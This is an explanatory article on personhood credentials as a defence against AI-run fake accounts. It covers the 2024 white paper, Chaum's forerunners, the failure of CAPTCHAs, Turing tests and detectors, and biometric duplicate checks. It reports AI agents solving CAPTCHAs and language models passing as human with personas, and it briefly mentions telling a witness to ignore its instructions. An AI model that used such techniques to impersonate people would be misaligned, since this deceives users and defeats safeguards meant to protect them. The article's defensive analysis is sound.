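# Personhood credentials against AI impersonators online

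## What personhood credentials are and who proposed them

A personhood credential is a digital credential that shows only that its holder is a real person who has received no other such credential from the same issuer. For example, a woman might get one by showing her passport to an organisation that issues them, then keep it in a wallet, an app that stores digital credentials and presents them on her behalf. Some weeks later, she signs up for a political forum that allows one account per person. Her wallet sends the forum a short cryptographic proof that she holds a valid credential and that nobody has yet used it to open an account there. The forum does not learn her name, age or nationality, and the issuer does not learn that she joined.

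If a forum bans a credential holder and she returns under a new username, the forum can detect that her credential has already opened an account and turn her away. A different forum would have an unrelated pseudonym for her, so the two forums could not find out that they share a member by comparing records. The credential does not restrict what she posts, so she can still paste in text from a chatbot. It shows only that a credential holder opened the account and that the same credential has not opened others on that forum.

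### Sockpuppets and Sybil attacks

A sockpuppet is an account presented as a person who does not exist, such as a dating profile for an invented woman whose operator wants money from the men who write to her. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent participants. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked the public in 2017 about repealing its net neutrality rules, bots filed nearly 18 million comments, so the commission could learn little about public opinion by counting the comments for and against.

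AI makes both kinds of deception cheaper and harder to spot, and older filters such as CAPTCHAs, the distorted-letter puzzles, are failing. Detecting AI-written text would not be enough. Nouran Soliman, an MIT graduate student who helped develop the idea of personhood credentials, imagined in a 2024 interview an internet full of AIs that reshare posts by real humans. The posts would be authentic, but the reshares would exaggerate how many people care about them. This is why a personhood credential limits how many accounts a person can have, regardless of what they post.

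Credentials help only indirectly against someone impersonating a particular living person. They carry no name, so a swindler posing as a famous actor may well hold a valid one, and a service cannot tell from it that he is lying. If the service catches him, it can suspend him and refuse his credential from then on, which makes a second attempt harder.

### The white paper of August 2024

The term comes from a white paper, *Personhood Credentials*, which Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and 29 others published in August 2024 and revised in January 2025. On 16 August 2024, MIT's news office presented it in an interview, Adam Zewe's *3 Questions* (2024), with Soliman and another graduate student, Tobin South. Only two of the 32 authors were from MIT, and the corresponding authors worked at OpenAI and Microsoft, though someone who read only the interview could take the proposal for an MIT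 project.

Two of those corresponding authors, Hitzig of OpenAI and Jain of Microsoft, told the Microsoft Research Podcast how the work came about. In an earlier paper they had listed about 16 possible remedies for generative AI's effects on online communication. They then picked out the ones they thought people in AI policy were neglecting. Cryptographers had spent decades on ways to prove a single fact about oneself, and Hitzig described the new paper as partly an effort to bring that work into the policy debate. Jain similarly described gathering people from digital identity, privacy, security and AI policy, and explaining the design and its trade-offs clearly.

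The white paper argues for a kind of system, without building one or testing one on users. Jain called it an open question whether credentials would give people more confidence in their dealings online.

Hitzig, an economist, saw the main finding as a way to avoid the familiar trade-off between anonymity and accountability online. The accountability is fairly limited, though. A service can shut out a holder who misbehaves, but someone the holder has injured cannot learn from the credential whom to sue. The white paper acknowledges this limit in its discussion of harm done by AI agents.

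### Three parties and two requirements

The issuer is the body that checks applicants and gives out credentials, such as a government, a company or a nonprofit. The person who receives a credential is the holder. The service is the website or app that asks for proof of a credential (called the relying party in security writing). Enrolment is the step in which the issuer checks the applicant and issues the credential. The holder can then use the credential with any number of services without enrolling again.

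The holder keeps the credential when using it. The wallet can instead send a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Soliman thought services could let people choose whether to use a credential.

The white paper sets two requirements for such a system. The first is the credential limit, which means an issuer gives each person at most one credential. To enforce this, the issuer needs an effective way to check at enrolment whether the applicant already has one. The credential must also expire, or the holder must re-authenticate periodically, because otherwise a stolen or purchased credential would keep working for whoever had it.

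The limit applies per issuer, so someone who enrols with four issuers can hold four credentials, and a forum that accepts all four may end up with four accounts per person. The authors chose this deliberately. A single issuer giving each person one credential would restrain deception most tightly, but it would have great power over everyone else. Having no limit would protect privacy but leave bot operators unrestrained. Several issuers, each with its own limit, leave a person with a handful of credentials, which the authors consider enough for choice but too few for large-scale deception.

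The other requirement is unlinkable pseudonymity. The holder has a separate pseudonym at each service, and the services and issuer cannot link these pseudonyms even by pooling their records. The issuer should keep as little identifying information as it can. From a proof, the service should learn only that this person holds a valid credential or, if the holder agrees, a valid credential not yet used there. The guarantee covers only the credential, so a site can still recognise visitors by their browser settings.

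Uniqueness and unlinkability are each easy to achieve by giving up the other. A national identity number belongs to one person but links everything that person does with it. Separate email addresses keep a person's accounts apart, but anyone can open fifty. Current research still treats the two properties as distinct. *BioBind* (2026), a design for binding the biometric check at enrolment to the resulting credential, cites a formal framework that defines them separately. Achieving both at once is difficult because the issuer must remember whom it has enrolled without being able to track them afterwards.

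The authors relied on AI being unable, in their view, to pass as a person offline or forge strong cryptography. South illustrated the first limit with the Department of Motor Vehicles, the office where Americans get their driving licences: "AIs can't turn up at the DMV, for instance." He also said that even the most sophisticated AIs could not fake or break cryptography. A short notice from MIT Media Lab, *How “personhood credentials” could help prove you’re a human online*, gives the same two premises. The offline step need not happen in front of the issuer or at the time of enrolment. A passport can stand in for it, since its owner must at some point have gone through the in-person steps to get one.

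### Forerunners

An anonymous credential is cryptographers' term for a credential that proves one claim and nothing else. On the podcast, Hitzig gave the example of a bartender asking a customer for proof of age. A driving licence also shows the customer's home address and whether they are an organ donor, while an anonymous credential would show only "over 18". A personhood credential is an anonymous credential that proves the claim "I am a person".

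The idea dates from 1984, and its first purpose was unrelated to AI. The cryptographer David Chaum worried about a "dossier society", in which organisations link their records on each individual into one file. His paper *A New Paradigm for Individuals in the Information Age* proposed a card-sized computer that would give each organisation a different pseudonym for its owner. An individual could obtain at most one pseudonym with a given organisation, and the organisations could not match the pseudonyms to one another even if they all conspired. Apart from the role of the issuer, these two properties are nearly the same as the two requirements set out for personhood credentials in 2024.

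A year later, Chaum's *Security Without Identification* (1985) added the issuer and explained the scheme with paper and envelopes. You write your pseudonyms on a slip, each in a zone reserved for one organisation, and seal the slip with carbon paper in an envelope whose window shows a single zone. An organisation that wants to vouch for you stamps a repeating pattern across the outside, and the carbon paper copies it onto the whole slip. You then move the slip to an envelope whose window shows a different zone. The next organisation sees the stamp beside the pseudonym it knows you by, but can't see your other pseudonyms.

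The zones stop anyone from using two pseudonyms with one organisation on the same slip, but a cheat could fill in another slip. So Chaum added an "is-a-person" organisation, which would give each human at most one signature, and other organisations would refuse slips without it. The "is-a-person" organisation might take a thumbprint and check that it was not already on file. Chaum thought the file would pose little danger because its keeper could not link the prints with anything. His argument does not address a government or a thief who wants the prints for some purpose other than linking them to pseudonyms.

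Chaum's scheme protected individuals more strongly than organisations. Organisations relied on codes to prevent cheating, and enough computation could in principle break those codes. Even if the codes were broken, no amount of computation could link a person's dealings with different organisations, because the organisations' records did not contain the information needed to do so.

In 2002, John Douceur of Microsoft Research showed what Chaum had assumed, that someone must do the checking. He studied peer-to-peer networks, which guard against bad machines by giving copies of a file or task to several machines. This precaution is useless if those machines are actually one machine using several names. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur named this trick and asked whether a network could prevent it without a central authority to certify identities.

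In practice, a network without a central authority cannot stop one party from posing as many. Suppose that newcomers must perform a task, such as a computation that the weakest honest machine can just manage. A party with a hundred times that machine's resources can pass as a hundred newcomers, and if the tests are not simultaneous, it can reuse those resources to pass as any number. Letting accepted members vouch for new ones does not help, because an attacker who controls enough vouchers can vouch for as many fake identities as it likes. Douceur's exceptions require nearly equal resources for everyone and simultaneous testing across the whole system, which is unrealistic on any large network.

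Douceur's model is limited to participants who interact only through messages, but he noted that methods for establishing human identities online generally depend on some direct contact in the physical world. *Proof-of-Personhood* (Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2017) proposed relying on such contact, by counting the people at a party, to create a cryptocurrency in which each person, rather than each computer or coin, has an equal chance of creating new money.

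The doors of a "pseudonym party" close at a fixed time. Attendees, who may wear masks, pass a line of organisers, who record a one-time cryptographic key for each person and stamp them with ink. Each attendee then moves to another room and may not return. Because nobody can be in both rooms at once, each person can register only one key, and the organisers do not need anyone's name. When the key's owner later opens an account with a service, they sign with the key, and the signature produces a tag that is always the same for that person at that service. The service stores the tag and rejects any later sign-up that produces it. Later designs use a similar number, called a nullifier, which is computed from the holder's secret and the service's name.

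Proof of personhood became the usual name in blockchain communities for systems that admit each person only once. Bryan Ford, one of the 2017 authors, had been working on the idea for much longer. Ford's *Personhood*, a dated list of talks and writing, begins in 2006 with a piece called "Sybil Parties". The 2024 paper introduced a new term because the blockchain systems often served a particular currency or voting scheme and often aimed to count everyone in the world, sometimes by biometrics. A personhood credential can be local and does not have to use biometrics. The mechanism was otherwise mostly the same, but the 2024 paper gave AI as the reason for wanting it, favored having several issuers, and was written for a different audience.

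### What the authors left open

The white paper endorses no particular system. Its authors disagree about whether enrolment should be based on government documents, biometrics, or a web of trust in which people vouch for one another. They also disagree about whether an ideal system would enrol people worldwide or only in one region, and they ask readers not to assume that the paper fully represents any one author's views. The unsettled basis for enrolment matters a lot because the credential limit can be no more reliable than the issuer's check, and the three methods fail in different ways.

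The paper also has a commercial tie, disclosed in a footnote to its acknowledgements. The authors thank an employee of Tools for Humanity for explaining how proof-of-personhood systems work. That company led the initial development of one such system, World ID, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded it. The footnote adds that the paper does not endorse World ID. Still, OpenAI sells the kind of AI that makes these credentials attractive, its chief executive co-founded a company that promotes one, and its staff were among the paper's lead authors. These ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong. The paper also prefers many issuers to one, which is not what a single vendor would have asked for.

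## Why tests and appearance no longer separate people from AI

Websites were trying to keep out bots and fake accounts long before anyone proposed personhood credentials. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) sort existing checks into five kinds: behavioural tests such as CAPTCHAs, payment, detection of AI-made content, selfie and document checks, and identifiers such as phone numbers and email addresses. They argue that these checks often fail against capable AI, shut out some honest people or compromise users' privacy.

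Each of these checks tests for something that used to be a sign of a person, such as recognising a bus in a photo or having a phone. None of them proves that the visitor is a person, let alone that they have only one account. This mattered little for a long time because deceivers needed human workers to run their fake accounts, which limited the number and quality of those accounts. AI removes much of the need for those workers.

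### CAPTCHAs and risk scores

A CAPTCHA asks the visitor to do a small task, such as picking out the squares of a photo that contain a bus, and treats success as a sign that the visitor is human. This worked while people saw better than software did, though even then anyone could get past the test by paying humans to solve it. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) reports that by 2010 there was a market in resold human labour, with puzzles solved for as little as one dollar per thousand.

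In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested common bot defences against tools an attacker can buy today. They built seven small web applications, put each behind a common bot defence, and kept them online for more than eight months before the final tests. They then tried seven commercial solving services and eight browser agents, which are AI systems that operate a web browser for a user. The solving services had a 100% success rate against defences that set a puzzle, and they charge between $0.10 and $5 per thousand puzzles.

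The same services succeeded only 23% of the time, on average, against reCaptcha v3, a Google system that scores each visit from 0 to 1 instead of setting a puzzle. The score is based on signals from the browser and the visitor's behaviour, and each site decides how high a score to require. reCaptcha v3 is also the most common of the defences tested. Ousat and colleagues found at least one of these defences on 35,786 popular sites, and reCaptcha v3 made up 67% of the deployments.

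That is less reassuring for defenders than it looks, because the score did not really measure whether a visitor was human. In controlled experiments, it depended strongly on the history of the visitor's browser and account, and any software using an established account inherited that account's trust. Ousat and colleagues see no easy fix, because sites must trust signals that ordinary people can produce, and attackers can acquire those signals too. People who guard their privacy fare worse. Porcelli notes that sites most often challenge visitors who share a network address, above all users of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from.

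Altering CAPTCHA images may stop an AI solver only temporarily. In *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, Salman and Bicakci (2026) built a solver that learns from each puzzle it encounters. It reached 85.4% accuracy on images from 16 categories, such as bicycles and crosswalks. When they altered the images to mislead the solver's fast component, that component's accuracy fell from 83% to zero, and retraining raised it to 65%. They also simulated a year in which the defender made new alterations to the images every month, and the solver recovered each time. The simulation did not cover switching to a different type of puzzle, which a real defender could do.

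General-purpose AI agents do less well. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on ten families of interactive puzzle. On clean pages, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and GPT-5.4 70%, while three others averaged about 20% or less. Claude Opus 4.6 solved only 55.5% of the puzzles that required clicking icons in the right order. Scores fell on cluttered pages, and fell further when a correct answer counted only if the agent's clicks and drags formed a valid record of solving the puzzle. Sites can therefore still catch some agents by checking how they reached an answer.

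This is consistent with the 100% in *Broken Gates*, because Song and colleagues tested a general agent working alone, whereas an attacker can hire a specialised service. A puzzle that stops an agent half the time also offers little protection if the agent can try again. An agent with a 55.5% chance of solving each puzzle gets through about nine times in ten if it has three independent tries. Making the puzzles harder would also make them harder for people, who have to solve them too.

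### Conversation as a test

A longer exchange should reveal more than a puzzle. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines by whether they could pass for human in conversation. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran what most scholars regard as his original version. An interrogator exchanges text messages simultaneously with two "witnesses", a person and an AI, who both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. After five minutes the interrogator has to pick one. If interrogators pick the AI half the time, they are doing no better than chance.

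The players were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers, and the analysis covered 1,023 games. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it had instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time with the same persona. They picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, so they could at least recognise a weak impostor.

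Without the persona, the win rates were much lower, at 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa, even though the models still had instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with some background on the game and recent news. In UC San Diego's press release on the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggested that models can appear human but are less good at figuring out how to do so. Needing a persona does little to protect websites, because a fraudster can write one and use it for thousands of accounts.

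The 73% means that GPT-4.5 fitted the interrogators' expectations of a human better than the human witnesses did, not that it is more human than people are. The human witnesses had no character to play, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that the witnesses might have matched the model if they had been given one. Even so, the test did not separate people from machines, because the interrogators could not pick out the person.

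More time did not help interrogators. In a replication with 15-minute conversations, they picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and LLaMa in 56%. Knowing about language models or using chatbots often did not make them more accurate. Those who typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions did best, but few tried this, and Jones and Bergen could not tell whether the tactics worked or whether better interrogators happened to use them. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) started from the expectation that Finnish would make imitation harder, but in 36 games the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

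In some experiments, people have been better at spotting AI. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), a small study of group chats, people generally told AI agents from humans fairly accurately, though they mistook some agents for people. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) had 1,916 human judges assess material from people and 37 AI systems. Judges who read finished chats recognised only 47% of the machine text as machine-made, according to Antipov's (2026) Russian news report on the study, *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей*. But in ten live conversations, where judges could choose their own questions, they always recognised GPT-3.5 Turbo.

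The judges identified GPT-3.5 every time partly because it sometimes refused to answer. When the researchers repeated the live test using Llama 3 70B with its safety restrictions switched off, the judges no longer got every answer right. GPT-3.5's refusals came from rules set by OpenAI, and anyone running their own copy of an open model can do without such rules.

A large website can hardly pay people to interview every newcomer, so the interviewer would probably have to be an AI as well. In *When machines judge humanness*, seven chatbots each put up to ten questions to a hidden participant, either a person or another AI with instructions to pass as one. There were 238 tests, and the judges identified an AI participant in only three of them. The fairer denominator is 98, the number Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, gives for the tests, because the remaining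 140 had human participants. (Twenty people took part, and seven judges for each makes 140.)

Müller (2026) reports in *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test* that the seven chatbot judges caught 6.1% of the AI participants that had minimal instructions and none of those with detailed instructions on personality, short answers and occasional slips of language. On average, the judges put the probability of being human at 88% for the AIs and 78% for the actual people. Because they tended to believe almost anyone, the study is better evidence about these chatbots as gatekeepers than about whether machines can detect machines at all. All seven chatbots were more than a year old when Müller wrote.

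### Detecting AI-made content

Software built for detection can do better than either people or chatbots. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, fairly simple classifiers, which look for patterns in words and sentence structure, beat the human judges on most tasks. Antipov reports that when the task was naming the objects in a picture, the classifiers recognised 72% of the machine answers and 90% of the human ones, which means they wrongly attributed one human answer in ten to a machine.

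Other methods look for marks or records instead of guessing from style. The maker of an AI model can build a watermark, a hidden pattern, into everything the model produces. Fingerprinting compares a file with a store of known AI output. Provenance metadata, attached to a file, records where it came from and how people edited it. These methods work when the makers of AI tools cooperate and the file arrives intact. But a deceiver can use a model without a watermark, perhaps an open one running on his own computer, and a screenshot of a picture does not carry the original's metadata. The absence of a mark is therefore very weak evidence that a person made the file.

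Finding a mark may not be strong evidence of deception either. Porcelli cites an estimate that about 35% of newly published websites in mid-2025 were AI-generated or AI-assisted, and many of the people behind them presumably had nothing to hide. A shopkeeper who has a chatbot fix her English is still a person speaking for herself, and a forum that removed her posts as AI text would silence the sort of user it wants.

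Even a perfect detector would miss the resharing network that Soliman imagined, because none of its posts are fake. Suppose an operator uses 5,000 accounts to repost genuine complaints about a new tax. The detector would correctly classify every post as written by a human. The platform might notice that the accounts act in concert, but it would again be judging behaviour, which AI can vary for each account.

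### Selfies, documents and live calls

In a typical selfie check, the applicant photographs an identity document and then their own face, and software or an employee compares the two. Some companies hold a live video call instead. Both checks measure how closely an image on a screen resembles a person or a document. These checks worked because making a convincing fake took skill and had to be repeated for each victim or account.

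In 2024, Adler and colleagues listed lifelike photos, video and audio among the things AI could already produce, including a realistic person on a video chat. A company that checks identity by selfie never meets the applicant and receives only images, which AI is good at making. They recommended that standards bodies reconsider how much to trust selfie-based checks that aren't backed by other evidence, such as the signed data in a passport's chip.

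Voices may be harder to fake than text, at least for the systems that *Human or Machine?* (2026) covered. Human judges there recognised 84% of the dialogues between a person and a machine, and 70% of those between two people. But if a bank relied on such judgements to screen 10,000 callers, 1,000 of them machines, it would turn away about 840 machines and 2,700 people, so roughly three out of four callers it refused would be human. Using software instead would be worse, since nine AI models averaged 45% accuracy on the same material, against 73% for people.

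Even a selfie check that could not be fooled would reveal far more than a forum needs. The ID document shows the person's name and date of birth, and the face photo can identify them elsewhere. Porcelli cites findings that, in US states requiring such checks, a single provider serves over 60% of the sites that verify their visitors and often requires people to submit a face photo and a government ID and disclose which site they want to visit. Chaum worried about organisations linking their records on each person, and this provider receives that information already linked.

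### Payment, phone numbers and email addresses

A fee tests whether somebody is willing to spend money on an account. It works well against spam that earns a fraction of a cent per message, but much less well when each account is worth more than it costs. At a hypothetical $5 a month, 1,000 fake accounts would cost $5,000 a month. A romance fraudster could recover that from a single victim, and a political campaign might regard it as cheap advertising. The same $5 could keep out an honest user in a poor country. Before AI, the operator also had to pay people to write the messages. Now the fee may be most of the expense, so a service would have to charge more to deter as many fraudsters as before.

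Asking for a credit card adds a name and a billing record to the account, and shows that a bank has checked the cardholder. But the cardholder may have several cards, and may not be the one typing.

Phone and email checks test whether a visitor can receive a message. Email addresses are free, so they slow down only a careless operator. Phone numbers usually cost money, which made them a reasonable deterrent when each account also took a worker's time to run. Porcelli objects that all such checks cost an attacker the same as they cost a user. The price of a number is small for someone who wants one account, but an attacker who expects to profit from every account can tolerate it too. Because people keep phone numbers for years, the numbers also make it easy to match their records across sites.

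Hardware checks are a stronger version of the same idea. A security key, or a phone whose maker vouches for it, can prove cryptographically that a genuine device is present. Apple devices already use such proofs to skip some CAPTCHAs. AI can't simply imitate the device, but a rack of 500 genuine phones would pass the same check, so the proof doesn't show that a different person is using each one.

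### What bot-traffic figures count

Discussions of the problem often cite the share of web traffic that comes from machines. Porcelli quotes a figure of more than 53% for 2025. As of December 2025, people made 47% of the requests for web pages on the network of Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. These figures count requests, and most programs that request pages don't pretend to be anyone, so the figures don't show that half the "people" online are fake.

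The automated share of web traffic is a poor measure of impersonation, because it could double without a single new impostor or stay the same while impostors multiplied. A search engine's crawler may fetch millions of pages to build an index. Some AI companies' crawlers fetch hundreds of thousands of pages for every visitor they send back to the site, so one crawler can generate more traffic than all the readers in a town. A scammer posing as a widow on a dating site may send only a dozen messages a day, which hardly affect the total, and if a person types them, they count as human traffic.

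Meta estimates that duplicate accounts make up roughly a tenth of its monthly active users and false accounts roughly 4%, according to figures Porcelli cites. Many duplicates are probably innocent, such as a second profile for work. But duplicates belong to real people, who would pass any test of humanity each time they opened an account.

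## How an issuer checks that an applicant is human and not already enrolled

At enrolment, an issuer needs a person check to establish that the applicant is human and a duplicate check to establish that they have not enrolled before. The person check alone would not stop someone from getting a second credential, because they would pass it both times.

The duplicate check works only if the issuer also checks that the applicant is a real person, because a made-up passport number or iris scan will not match any existing record. If an issuer searched its records flawlessly but could not recognise a forged document, a cheat could collect one credential for each person he invented.

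An issuer can base these checks on identity documents, biometrics (body measurements such as fingerprints or iris patterns) or vouching by other people. Adler and colleagues note that an issuer can combine these methods and need not run the underlying system itself. For example, a nonprofit could rely on government passports.

### Identity documents

An issuer that accepts passports relies mostly on the passport office to have checked, years earlier, that the applicant is human. The issuer must still check that the passport is genuine and belongs to the applicant, and that nobody has already enrolled with it.

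Many passports contain a chip that a phone can read at close range. The chip stores details such as the owner's name, date of birth and photograph, along with a digital signature by the issuing country. Only the country has the secret key needed to make the signature, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody has changed the birth date or replaced the photograph, the check fails. The chips follow a standard overseen by the United Nations, so the same software can check passports from many countries. An issuer checking an American identity card remotely often has only a photo or video of the card, and those are easy to fake.

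A valid signature does not show that the passport belongs to the applicant, who could have stolen it. The issuer still has to compare the applicant's face with the signed photograph, and if it does this over the internet, it is again judging images on a screen. But a cheat now needs a genuine passport for every credential, and genuine passports are much harder to get in large numbers than AI-generated faces.

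To catch duplicates, the issuer can keep a list of ID numbers already used. When a woman applies, the issuer checks that her number isn't on the list and adds it. Her phone then creates a pair of keys, and the issuer puts the public one on a separate list of valid credentials, without recording which ID number it belongs to. If she applies again, the issuer finds her number and refuses her, but it can't tell which credential is hers. Adler and colleagues warn that other details can reveal the connection. For example, if both lists recorded the time of each entry, anyone who had them could match the entries.

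The list of used numbers still reveals who has enrolled. Scrambling the stored numbers would not hide much by itself, because there are only a billion possible nine-digit numbers, and a thief who knew the method could scramble them all and compare the results with the list.

The duplicate check is less reliable when one person can have several documents. A dual national may have two passports, and in many countries a renewed passport has a new number, which would not be on the list. A number that stays with a person for life, such as a tax number, works better, although Adler and colleagues expect edge cases there too. They consider a credential stronger evidence of a distinct person if it is based on a document that is hard to get many of, so a passport is a better basis than a library card.

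European Union law is more explicit about uniqueness. Every member state must offer its residents a digital identity wallet containing "person identification data", an official record of who they are. Porcelli reports that a 2024 regulation requires this data to be unique for the member state. According to a European Commission paper that Porcelli cites, having the data is also sufficient indication that the user is human. An issuer could therefore use the same record for both checks.

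However, the rule applies within each state, so it does not by itself prevent a person with ties to two states from having a record in each. Wallet software causes a more immediate problem, because a state issues the data to a particular installation of a wallet, and one person may have several. In Porcelli's design, the issuer recognises returning applicants by a pseudonym that their wallet generates, to avoid recording their names. A second wallet generates a second pseudonym, and current specifications also let users delete a pseudonym and get a new one in the same wallet.

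The issuer could try to recognise the official record instead of the pseudonym. But that would depend on the kind of linking the design is supposed to avoid, and it would stop working once wallets began presenting a fresh copy of the record each time. Until wallets can limit each person to one pseudonym per issuer, an issuer that wants to know as little as possible about its applicants cannot rely on the legal guarantee of uniqueness.

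### Biometrics

A biometric issuer measures the applicant's body. A device captures an image, for example of both irises, and software reduces it to a template, which is a string of numbers describing the image's distinctive features. The issuer then compares the template with the gallery, the collection of templates from everyone already enrolled. This takes more comparisons than unlocking a phone with a face, which requires only one, with the phone's owner.

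To check that the applicant is human, the device scanning the eye has to distinguish a living eye from a printed photograph, a screen or a patterned contact lens. Adler and colleagues point out that ordinary cameras may not be sensitive enough to catch such fakes, but outsiders can't easily verify that a purpose-built scanner has no hidden back door. Publishing the scanner's design helps, but it doesn't prove that the machine the applicant uses follows it.

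Irises suit the duplicate check because they vary so much. The Cambridge computer scientist John Daugman devised the best-known iris template, the IrisCode, which consists of 2,048 bits (ones and zeros). When software compares the codes of two different eyes, about half the bits disagree, as they would by chance. Codes from two images of the same eye disagree much less, though poor focus or a drooping eyelid will always change some bits. The software reports a match if the share of disagreeing bits falls below a chosen threshold.

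Neighbouring bits tend to agree, so the 2,048 bits have only about as much variety as 245 independent coin tosses. Daugman explains in *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity* that fewer than one in a billion runs of 245 tosses produce less than 30% heads. An issuer can therefore accept a match when nearly a third of the bits disagree and still very rarely confuse two people.

Daugman's theory predicts one false match in 3.1 million comparisons at a threshold of 33%, and one in 1.1 billion at 30%. NIST, the US standards institute, tested these predictions with 1.2 trillion comparisons between two groups of people who lived so far apart that nobody could belong to both. It measured one false match in 3.4 million at 33%, and one in 2 billion at 30%.

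Faces vary much less than irises, because everyone's eyes, nose and mouth are in roughly the same places. Daugman took one false match in 1,000 comparisons as a good benchmark for face recognition when image quality varies. About 1% of people have an identical twin, and the face algorithms in NIST's tests could not tell identical twins apart. But identical twins' irises differ as much as those of strangers.

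### The arithmetic of searching everyone

Suppose that the software wrongly matches two different people with probability *f*, and that *N* people have enrolled. An honest newcomer avoids a false match with any one of them with probability 1 − *f*. If the comparisons are independent, she avoids a false match with all of them with probability (1 − *f*)^*N*. The issuer therefore wrongly refuses her with probability

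1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

The table gives this probability for several illustrative false-match rates. The last column uses 18 million people, about the number that World, the organisation behind World ID, says it has verified.

| False-match rate *f* | 1,000 enrolled | 1 million enrolled | 18 million enrolled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a thousand | 63% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 63% | practically 100% |
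| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 0.0018% |

Because an issuer compares each applicant with everyone already enrolled, even a very low false-match rate can be too high. At one false match in a million comparisons, an issuer with 18 million people enrolled would turn away practically every newcomer. At one in a billion, it would falsely match about 1.8% of newcomers, and it would already have made about 160,000 false matches while enrolling the first 18 million people. At one in a trillion, it would have made about 160.

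Comparisons are not independent, because some people resemble many others. *BioBind*, the November 2026 design for binding the biometric check to the credential, tests the formula on photographs of faces. With 1,645 people enrolled and a fairly loose threshold, the formula predicted that 98% of newcomers would be falsely refused, but the software refused 83%, so the formula is a better guide to the trend than to the exact figure.

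The issuer can reduce false refusals by demanding a closer match, but then it will miss more people who are already enrolled. Results that NIST updated in May 2026 show this trade-off for one iris algorithm searching a gallery of 500,000 people. With both eyes, the algorithm missed 0.51% of enrolled people when the threshold produced false matches for 1% of those not enrolled. Cutting false matches to 0.1% raised misses only to 0.61%. With one eye, the same change raised misses from 1.2% to 11.3%.

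Those results don't apply directly to a bigger gallery. If 0.1% of newcomers falsely match someone in a gallery of 500,000, the false match rate is about two per billion comparisons. By the formula, the same threshold would falsely match about 3.5% of newcomers if 18 million people had enrolled. The issuer would have to tighten the threshold further and accept more misses.

Using both eyes makes a large gallery much more practical, because a person's two irises are almost independent. Daugman calculates that if both have to match with no more than 29% of bits disagreeing, the false-match rate falls to about 1 in 10^20. At that rate, a gallery of 12 billion people would probably contain no false matches.

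Irises vary more in some populations than in others. Daugman reports variation equivalent to 225 to 265 coin tosses depending on ethnic group, with 228 in a West African database. With one eye and a threshold of 28%, about 134,000 people could enrol at the low end of that range before any false match became likely, compared with about 1.02 million at the high end. An issuer that sets one threshold for everyone will therefore probably refuse honest applicants from some populations more often than from others.

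### How World splits the search among computers

Keeping a gallery of iris codes in one place is dangerous because people can't change their irises if the codes are stolen. World tries to search its gallery without any one computer holding a complete code.

Applicants enrol at the Orb, a spherical scanner. According to World's description, quoted in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb photographs the applicant's eyes and face to confirm that they are human. It then computes an iris code for the duplicate check, encrypts the images and sends them to the applicant's phone. The iris code goes to a group of computers that together search the gallery. In Biometric Update's *World ID talk deconstructs decentralized identity model for age of bots*, a speaker for the project describes the search as asking "have you seen this code before?"

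The computers answer it using multi-party computation, which lets several machines calculate a result from data that none of them can read. For example, three computers can hide the number 7 by holding one number each: 61, 83 and 63. These add up to 207, and the last two digits, 07, are the secret. If the first two numbers are chosen at random, no single computer can learn anything about the secret from its number. If the computers also hold numbers that hide a second secret in the same way, each can add its two numbers together, and the three results combine to give the sum of the secrets. World's protocol uses more elaborate arithmetic to measure how closely two iris codes match without reassembling either one.

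Least Authority, an outside auditor, reviewed the first version and confirmed in its *Worldcoin MPC Protocol for Uniqueness Check Final Audit Report* that neither the computers nor a central authority had access to a full iris code. But that version did not yet encrypt the pieces of the newcomer's code sent in for the search, and the auditors considered this encryption necessary for full privacy. The protocol also had no formal specification or security proof at the time, and the audit did not cover whether the specification was sound.

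In the newer version of World's system, described in Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*, the applicant's device encrypts the code for each computer, and the computers together output only whether there was a match. World says the system makes 50 million comparisons a second. At one comparison per person, it could search a gallery of 18 million in less than half a second.

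Even when the data is split, the check depends on trust. According to *BioBind*, World's published protocol assumes that the computers follow the rules and that most of them do not collude. The computers can also only search for the codes they receive. If someone tampered with an Orb so that it sent codes for invented eyes, a correctly run search would still find each one to be new.

### Cheating a duplicate check that works

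*BioBind* starts from the observation that a search can give the right answer and the issuer can still end up giving one person two credentials. The design therefore sets four conditions for enrolment:

1. The template that the issuer searches for, the one it stores and the one it ties to the credential must all come from the same capture. Otherwise a cheat could have her own template searched and a string of zeros stored, and the next search would not find her.
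2. Each successful enrolment must add exactly that template to the gallery and leave the other entries alone. Otherwise a dishonest computer could throw the new template away and report success.
3. A finding that the applicant is new must count only if the gallery has not changed since the search.
4. The finding must be correct for the template and the gallery that the computers searched.

The gallery must not change between the search for an applicant and the storing of her template, because two enrolments can overlap. Suppose a woman opens two enrolment sessions at nearly the same time. Both search the gallery before it contains her template, and both searches correctly find no match. One session stores her template and issues a credential. The other then does the same, relying on a search result that is now out of date, so she has two credentials even though every component worked properly.

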